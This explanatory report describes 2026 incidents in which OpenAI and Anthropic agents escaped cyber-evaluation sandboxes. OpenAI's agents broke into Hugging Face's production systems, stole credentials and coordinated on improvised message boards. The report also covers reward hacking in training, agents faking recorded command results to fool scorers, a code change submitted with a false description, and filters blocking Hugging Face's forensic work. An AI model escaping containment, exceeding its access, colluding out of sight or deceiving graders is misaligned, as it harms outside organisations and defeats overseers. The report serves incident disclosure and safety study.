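# The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the White House AI review meeting of August 2026

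## How AI models are tested for hacking ability, and the order in which the break-ins became known

In 2026 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The models were taking tests of their hacking ability, and they reached these real systems over the internet while looking for a way to pass. Nobody had told them to attack the organisations. Most of the cases became public between 16 July and 4 August 2026. On 4 August the White House met AI companies about a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of new models before release. Press reports commonly say the break-ins explain why the framework concentrates on hacking. Whether that is right depends on what the models did and who knew about it when.

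### What a hacking test involves

An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. In the runs that went wrong at Anthropic, Claude worked this way for roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the test that OpenAI's models were taking in July, points out that a model able to turn a software flaw into a working attack can help defenders decide which flaws to repair first. The same model also lowers the expertise an attacker needs. Before releasing a model, developers therefore run cyber evaluations, which test how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July break-in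 that the results inform how strong the protections around the released model have to be.

The classic format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also use for training. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the model gets a fictional scenario, such as being an employee of a made-up company who is attacking its internal systems. The model has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag, by any method it likes. Builders fill the scenario with realistic detail because a test on an obviously fake network would be a poor measure of what the model could do on a real one. This realism also means that a realistic-looking target doesn't give the model clear evidence that it has strayed outside the exercise.

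Anthropic ran its first cyber evaluations in February 2025, on a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises called Cybench, and added harder tests as its models improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, where an agent works through a long attack on its own. The test described in AISI's *Incident Report* compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

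Outside firms build some of these tests. Irregular, a company that builds evaluations, made the exercises in all of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic uses such partners because they offer a wider variety of scenarios than one developer could build, and an independent view of its models. But the two companies have to agree on what the test machines can reach, and Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other on this point. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company noticed until July. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

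Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why models are also unusually likely to go too far in cyber evaluations. These evaluations favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings and getting round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's first search for break-ins alone covered 141,006 runs, enough for behaviour that occurs once in tens of thousands of attempts to appear.

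### What a sandbox keeps in, and what it lets through

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from the internet and from real systems. At OpenAI, each run had its own container, which worked like a small separate computer with a command line and the ability to install software. OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately.

An agent needs the usual software tools to be tested properly, and programmers normally download these from public registries on the internet. The containers had no direct internet access, so OpenAI set up an internal store, running a product called Artifactory, between them and the registries. The store itself could reach the internet, and in July the agents got out by exploiting a zero-day in it (a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it).

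AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it too. Its sandbox protected AISI's own systems from the agents, but not anyone else's. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep cyber evaluations off the internet by default and to check before each one that the sandbox is sealed. It also wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such a description can be false, as it was on Irregular's machines, and mislead the model about where it is.

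### ExploitGym

OpenAI's models broke out during a test called ExploitGym, which is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers can use to compare models. Academic researchers at Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and elsewhere designed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, gave the researchers access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

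It has 898 tasks, each based on a known flaw in real software: 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 the kernel of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an exploit, a working attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. A flag is placed where only such an attack should be able to reach it.

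A captured flag counts only if a second AI agent reads the full record of the attempt and decides that the attack used the flaw in question rather than an easier way in. In the tests that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In the other cases, the model got in through a different flaw in the practice target. Wang and colleagues rightly regard this as an important sign of capability. It is also an early and harmless example of agents taking whatever route to the flag was open.

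Wang and colleagues obtained the headline scores with the standard defences of modern software turned off. When they repeated the successful tasks with those defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But each agent had only one attempt and two hours per task, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. OpenAI's models in July were newer than any in the paper, and some had far larger budgets for reasoning than OpenAI's public products allow.

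The benchmark's designers did not have a proven solution for every task, and they warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI has since identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models answered correctly over many attempts. Anthropic now wants its partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do so.

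### Why the safeguards are off

Companies put safeguards around the models they release, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, monitors, and standing instructions on how to behave. They often switch these off in cyber evaluations, because a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters rather than the model. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters stopped it before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than initial exploration. With the filters off, the same model solved 120 tasks.

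A model keeps the caution it learned in training when its filters are removed. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds with no filter in place. Among the tests that went wrong, the three cases Anthropic reported in July involved models that still had their safety training, while OpenAI (2026), in its statement of 21 July, described its models as running with "reduced cyber refusals".

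The safety of this kind of testing depends almost entirely on the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that running models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, but the sandbox was open in each of its own cases.

### The order of events

The first public report came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure, the live systems that run its services. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords, tokens or keys that give access to a system). Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the attack, or whose it was.

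Five days later, OpenAI said one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Only the day before, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had disclosed another escape, in which an unreleased model, since paused, got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Hugging Face news led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases. AISI found its case separately, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July.

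Two longer accounts followed the White House meeting. OpenAI published its technical findings on 26 August (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed a fourth case that its first search had missed; Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | When the models acted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an unknown agent system | 11–13 July |
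| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 11–13 July (the same break-in) |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three cases | The earliest in April; no date for each case |
| 3 August | An official says that the government's testing framework is complete | |
| 4 August | The White House meets AI companies about the framework | |
| 4 August | AISI reports attempts by agents to attack real people and organisations | 25–28 July |
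| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth case | January |

The earliest break-in in the table was the last to become public, about eight months after it happened. Anthropic's other cases are harder to date. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentions June 2026 as the apparent date, but this is only a hint about when the run took place. The AISI entry differs from the others because the most serious attempts in that test failed.

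By the time of the White House meeting, anyone following the news could have known about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first three cases. AISI's report came out the same day. Nobody outside Anthropic could have taken the January case into account, because Anthropic did not find it until August.

The order for the framework dates from 2 June, before any of these disclosures and six weeks before Hugging Face's. Some of Anthropic's break-ins had happened by then, but Anthropic did not learn of them until it began its search on 23 July. The press account therefore has to show what the break-ins added to a plan the government had already started.

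## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Many of the models and datasets that developers share on Hugging Face are public, but users can make a dataset private or require their approval for access. When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers process it so that others can preview and search its contents. OpenAI's agents got in through this processing, which Hugging Face described as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", since the servers have to handle files made by strangers.

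### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

Agents in several of OpenAI's test runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets or solutions connected with ExploitGym. The guess was sensible because researchers routinely publish benchmark material on the site, and it held files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a somewhat different motive. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks from public material. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI to check their methods, as in the published tests. They hoped that records of other models' attempts, stored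 on Hugging Face, would show how the check worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

The second account has better evidence about motive because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts). Hugging Face had to infer the attacker's motive from its actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits and could redact non-public information. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. It made mistakes, some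 of which they were slow to catch, so their counts are best treated as estimates.

### Out of the sandbox, 7 to 10 July

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after repairing damage that earlier agents had done to its internal software store. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

At six minutes past midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached the public internet through the store. They first visited the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. That day, agents also discovered that they could leave one another messages in the store, and they turned it into a message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents using the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there by 13 July. Some agents asked for test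 material from Hugging Face on the first day.

On 9 July the agents acquired two bases outside OpenAI. One was an application that a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put online without requiring a login. The application ran CyberGym tasks, and an agent broke in to look for a solution left by an earlier run. It found nothing useful, but the application gave the agents freer access to the internet than the store did, so they kept using it. The other was an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", which stores software files for its users. The agents found a credential for the account in a public archive and began keeping data and tools there.

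The same morning, the agent that had started the main message board came across a dataset on Hugging Face containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. At 09:41 on 10 July another agent found 14 of them, which belonged to users and were lying exposed in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. They allowed the holder to upload and change material. The agent posted them to the board. (Wijk and colleagues, who followed the same agent through its transcript, mention only two working credentials.)

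For the rest of that day, many of the agents tried fairly ordinary ways to get in. They tried to open accounts, apparently without success, and requested access to restricted datasets. A few of these requests went through. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server, but nobody at either company connected this with a runaway test.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

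The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began early on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 an agent got one of the servers to disclose its internal settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. Within half an hour these were on the message board. Agents that had been trying other ways of cheating switched to Hugging Face, and around noon hundreds more joined them.

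At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face worker, one of the machines that process datasets. Until then the agents could only read what the servers returned. That evening an agent built a tool for controlling workers remotely, and the number of affected machines grew. OpenAI eventually confirmed that its agents had run code on 41 production workers and taken full control of at least one of the underlying machines.

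The workers held credentials for other parts of the company. By 21:06 the agents had one for Hugging Face's corporate VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems, and another for its staff messaging platform. Around midnight an agent used a further credential to list about 54 destinations in Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. It gained read-only administrator access to one cluster, a group of machines managed as a unit. Early on 12 July, other agents started programs in two connected clusters, including one program that ran with high privileges. The agents had gone from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

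At about 01:30 that night, a large share of the agents had stopped running simultaneously. They included all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned that a budget was about to run out.

The attack slowed after that, but the remaining agents went further into the company. On 12 July they gathered credentials from workers in four cloud regions, including those for production databases, code repositories and dozens of outside services. They also got the benchmark files they had come for. One agent encrypted a private 16 MB archive of CyberGym material, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another used the launchpad at Modal to download a private 731 MB CyberGym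 file from a user's account, and by 17:28 an agent had brought a copy back to OpenAI's test environment.

Shortly before 23:00 the agents enrolled the Modal customer's application in Hugging Face's VPN. This got them past the network protections around the company's source code, and by 00:50 on Monday 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also changed a private repository and submitted the change, with an innocuous, false description, as a draft for inclusion in the company's code. The draft set off an automated process, but the change never entered the main code or reached any released product.

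Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day and contacted Modal to get them removed from the launchpad. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One received an error message, concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. These figures include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from records on the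 launchpad and from its own records.

Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been a single attacker, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. The agents shared a launchpad, tools and stolen credentials, so their work would have looked to Hugging Face like one continuous campaign.

### What each model did

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already made available to the public.

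The research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Its agents found the 14 user credentials, got the first production credentials out of Hugging Face and built the tool for controlling the workers. They also carried out the main line of attack, which went from the workers to the clusters, the VPN, the messaging platform and the private code.

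The GPT-5.6 Sol agents mostly repeated or used what others had found. One confirmed that some exposed user credentials worked, and it created a new repository on Hugging Face. Another ran code on a production worker using a method that had already worked elsewhere. It obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its attempts to see more of the cluster. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models. At Organization 1, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used exposed credentials to add a label to an existing repository.

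The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a small part but did two serious things. It ran code on another company's production machine and published some of that company's private data. It is much less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken into Hugging Face by itself, because its agents had access to the research model's discoveries through the board.

### The other organisations, and the extent of the damage

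Hugging Face is the only organisation whose platform the agents are known to have compromised; elsewhere they got into individual accounts. OpenAI said on 28 July that they had accessed four accounts on four services in connection with the attack. They used one as a relay and another to store data, which fits the Modal customer's application and the account at Organization 1. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI says did not help them attack Hugging Face. They had also entered a few accounts during other evaluations.

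The Modal customer lost control of the environment running its application, but Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform or the barriers between its customers. OpenAI found no evidence that Organization 1 was affected beyond the use of that one user's account. The agents also passed data through public web tools, including sites for sharing text and taking screenshots, but did not break into them.

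The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. According to the company's summary, as quoted by Schneier, the only customer records the agents read were operational data about dataset searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and its published software was clean. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

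Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The narrow choice of files supports this. But the agents had obtained credentials for production databases, internal messages and cloud accounts, along with some of the company's source code. Customers suffered little harm mainly because the agents were after test material, and an attacker who wanted to do harm could have done far more with the same access.

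### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

Hugging Face detected the attack partly with AI. Its monitoring system uses language models to pick out real threats from the routine noise in security records, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced that a serious alert would now reach a member of staff within minutes on "any day of the week". Since the worst of the attack fell on a weekend, this suggests the timing had slowed the response.

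Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. At that stage Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

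Safeguards on commercial models then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted and let the company do in hours what would usually have taken days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems again.

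OpenAI's models had therefore attacked with their filters off, while the filters on commercial models prevented Hugging Face from getting their help. Filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the transcripts, until OpenAI removed the filters for them. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens. It did not conclude that commercial models should go without such filters. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives defenders access to its models' security capabilities.

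### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then, OpenAI's agents had been out on the internet for nine days.

A different attack prompted the investigation that led to the answer. On 19 July, agents in new test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and at 12:03 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the software store. That afternoon the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some ran on a third model, an unreleased relative of the Astra model that OpenAI was then preparing to release. These agents had found keys and code that the earlier attackers had left in the store. At 17:37 OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

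On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from the account at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same account at Organization 1. The programmer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's August talk, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

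In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face at the time. The two companies made the connection when they compared findings, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and a week after Hugging Face removed the agents.

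OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and cut the test environments off from the software store. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It had reported that all workloads involving that family of models were shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in light use.

Schneier asks why the United States is not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and thinks it would have set off an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done the same. The comparison with the worm is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to leave the sandbox, and the law is largely concerned with intentional access.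 It would be easier to argue that OpenAI ran the test carelessly than that it intended to break in.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI published a statement the day after it made the link, and described its findings as preliminary. It added to the statement on 28 and 29 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. Its account changed considerably over that period.

| | 21 July | 28 and 29 July | 26 August |
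|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | The second model is an internal prototype, never meant for release | The prototype did most of the work; a separate list of what GPT-5.6 Sol did |
| Reach at Hugging Face | Code run on its servers, using stolen credentials and unknown flaws | A compromise of the platform | 41 workers, several clusters, four private code repositories |
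| Other organisations | No mention | Four accounts on four services | Details of the Modal customer and Organization 1 |
| Contact between agents | No mention | No mention | Message boards inside the software store |
| Outside help | Joint investigation with Hugging Face | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Separate report by METR and Redwood staff |

In its 28 July update, which contained most of the new facts, OpenAI wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This corrected the impression that a product about to go on sale had led the attack. The statement was narrow, because it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out, or the relative of Astra, which had targeted OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. The next day's update was mainly about the outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike.

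In August, OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and in a technical report that the agents had shared credentials, handed out tasks and built on one another's work. This was the biggest addition to its July statements, which had given the impression of models working on their own to get the answers to a test. Such coordination changes the problem for defenders, because removing one agent does little if hundreds of others already have what it found. OpenAI now calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

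The August report also showed that agents had first used the software store to reach the internet in May, earlier than previously reported. In July OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's failure to act on warning signs.

OpenAI has not named Organization 1. It also had Wijk and colleagues leave out some figures on the scale of the runs and some background on how it trained and used the research model.

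## Why OpenAI's models did it, and the warnings that were missed

OpenAI treats the break-in as a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Its August report attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": unsolvable tasks, a model that would work on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it further off course. The company also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. These explanations are compatible, but some are much better supported by evidence than others.

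### Tasks that could not be solved

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model has solved are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents had been equally likely to use the board whatever their task, that share would have been close to 22%, so getting stuck was clearly a major reason they used it.

The agent that started the main board was stuck in this way. Wijk and colleagues write that the flaw it had to exploit affected only data that the program discarded without using, so no attack using it could have reached the flag. The agent worked this out, noticed that many others were using the same software store, and left a message there asking for ideas.

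It is less certain how many of the 198 tasks are impossible rather than just very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30–40% of all the tasks are impossible, which would be roughly 270 to 360. Yet OpenAI's models have answered all but 198. Either the estimate is too high or the models found some answers without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an answer relied on.

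Agents also looked for a way out when the task had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the software store and failed. ExploitGym had unusually many dead ends, but any task with a missing file or a broken link could lead an agent to do the same.

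An unsolvable task explains why an agent would look for another way to succeed, but not why hundreds of agents broke into a company instead of giving up.

### Persistence

OpenAI says its models acted this way because they rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. To measure what the models could do at their best, it gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI says the chance of an agent taking part in the Hugging Face attack could also rise with the amount of reasoning and the difficulty of the task.

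OpenAI's comparison is consistent with two explanations. An agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across the board, even if its inclination to cheat never changes. Or the inclination may grow as legitimate attempts fail. The effects of difficulty and running time are also hard to separate, because an agent that finds a solution can submit it and stop, while an agent given an unsolvable task tends to keep running.

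The choice of model probably mattered too, since most of the attacking agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. But it is impossible to say how much more likely that model was to attack without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

Large budgets also let some agents become organisers. The founder of the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board and coordinated much of the research into cheating. In this way, a few long-running agents could influence hundreds of others.

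### What training had rewarded

OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a stolen answer scores as well as one the model worked out itself.

In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library, a package of ready-made code, without seeing the original. It was supposed to work out what the library did by feeding inputs to the hidden original and comparing the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, the agent found a weakness in the set-up that gave it access to the stored original, which it copied into its submission.

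The copy matched perfectly and earned a reward. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the behavior that earned it, including searching its surroundings for weaknesses and taking the answer from somewhere it was not supposed to reach. Both habits are useful on many other tasks.

In another task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly, and again earned a reward. A task that was impossible as designed had taught the model that breaking the rules of its environment earns rewards.

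After the break-in, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training for similar cases. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model, and that probing of systems outside the task had increased over at least one of them. Most of the cheating was mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. OpenAI points out that developers often want a model to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide what to penalise.

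Training also seems to have encouraged the agents to cooperate. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams using an official communication tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and training reinforced this too. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

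The research model had been trained while agents were using the software store as a message board and a way onto the internet. So when its agents set up new boards in July, they were returning to a method that had worked during training.

This makes training the most convincing explanation for how far the agents went, but also the one outsiders have checked least. OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it searched the old records. A model that becomes more capable during training will also find more weaknesses, so some of the increase could have happened without the rewards. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and see whether it behaved differently.

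### Where the outside assessment agrees and differs

At OpenAI's request, Wijk and colleagues added a seventh and last question to their assessment, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. They concluded that it did. Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and because the tasks concerned existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions of it. This led them to the store and the message board. Large joint projects were possible because many agents ran at once and had large budgets.

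OpenAI's list leaves out the agents' mistaken belief that a second AI would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, so without this belief they could have submitted their flags and stopped. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 said they joined partly to learn about the scorer or reach it, though an AI sorted the agents' reasons and the researchers had little time to check its work.

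The agents understood what the test allowed. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and many wrote that it was out of scope. One considered it malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a suggestion to email a dataset's owner from an account the agents had found, because this would manipulate a real person. But such objections rarely stopped the agents. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

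The agents evidently had a strong influence on one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, just to get information for the others. Reward hacking alone doesn't explain these experiments, because an agent trying only to raise its own score would let others take the risk.

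Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had invented one of these experiments withdrew its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. OpenAI's finding about teamwork could explain the rest of the generosity, since a model rewarded for helping its team may go on to help any group of agents it meets. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from a researcher but could not investigate it.

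The two accounts conflict on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. They believe a scorer would have used transcripts like these if OpenAI had run one. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but its reassurance is hard to reconcile with this evidence. The faked results the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and showed little sign of wanting to deceive people. They showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, which remained the best evidence of their motives.

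The assessment can't confirm OpenAI's account of training or of the missed warnings, because the agreed scope excluded both, along with the question of whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The criticism applies mainly to what they were not allowed to examine. They had far more evidence about the agents'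 reasoning than anyone else outside OpenAI, and they published findings that the company had little reason to welcome.

### The signals before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem in the two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the software store asking for a missing file; others find such notes and add their own | None reported |
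| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the store; a monitoring tool then raises an alert about scanning of the internal network | Staff trace the scanning to the run and advise that there is no need to stop it |
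| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents puts the store out of action; staff discover the administrator-level compromise | Staff take the store offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |

By late May, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents in contact with one another and agents on the internet, the two things that made the July attack possible. Agents had also started using strangers' credentials at Hugging Face, the company they would later attack. On 13 May an agent searched the site for a missing file, using a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. On 26 May agents used six more such credentials to try to create material there, and set up a relay on the site for reaching the internet. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July break-in.

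The decision on 27 June to let an ExploitGym run continue is the hardest to defend. The staff who responded to the alert had correctly worked out that agents in the run were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The agents kept control of the store for another week and ran their own programs on it, until it stopped working under the load. The staff may have taken the activity as a sign that the test was working, since a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce hacking.

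When staff found the compromise on 5 July, they fixed the weakness that had given the agents administrator control, and they reported it to the software's maker the next day. They were less thorough with the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the board existed, or how much the contact between agents mattered. But the staff who handled the June alert had known about the board for more than a week. Rebuilding the store erased the old messages, but within about a day of the restart the agents were back on the internet and leaving messages in a new way.

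Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the break-in. The July attack came from new runs and relied on a different flaw in the rebuilt store, and the research model had already learned to use the store in this way. OpenAI would have had to keep its cyber evaluations closed until it understood why agents were leaving messages in the store.

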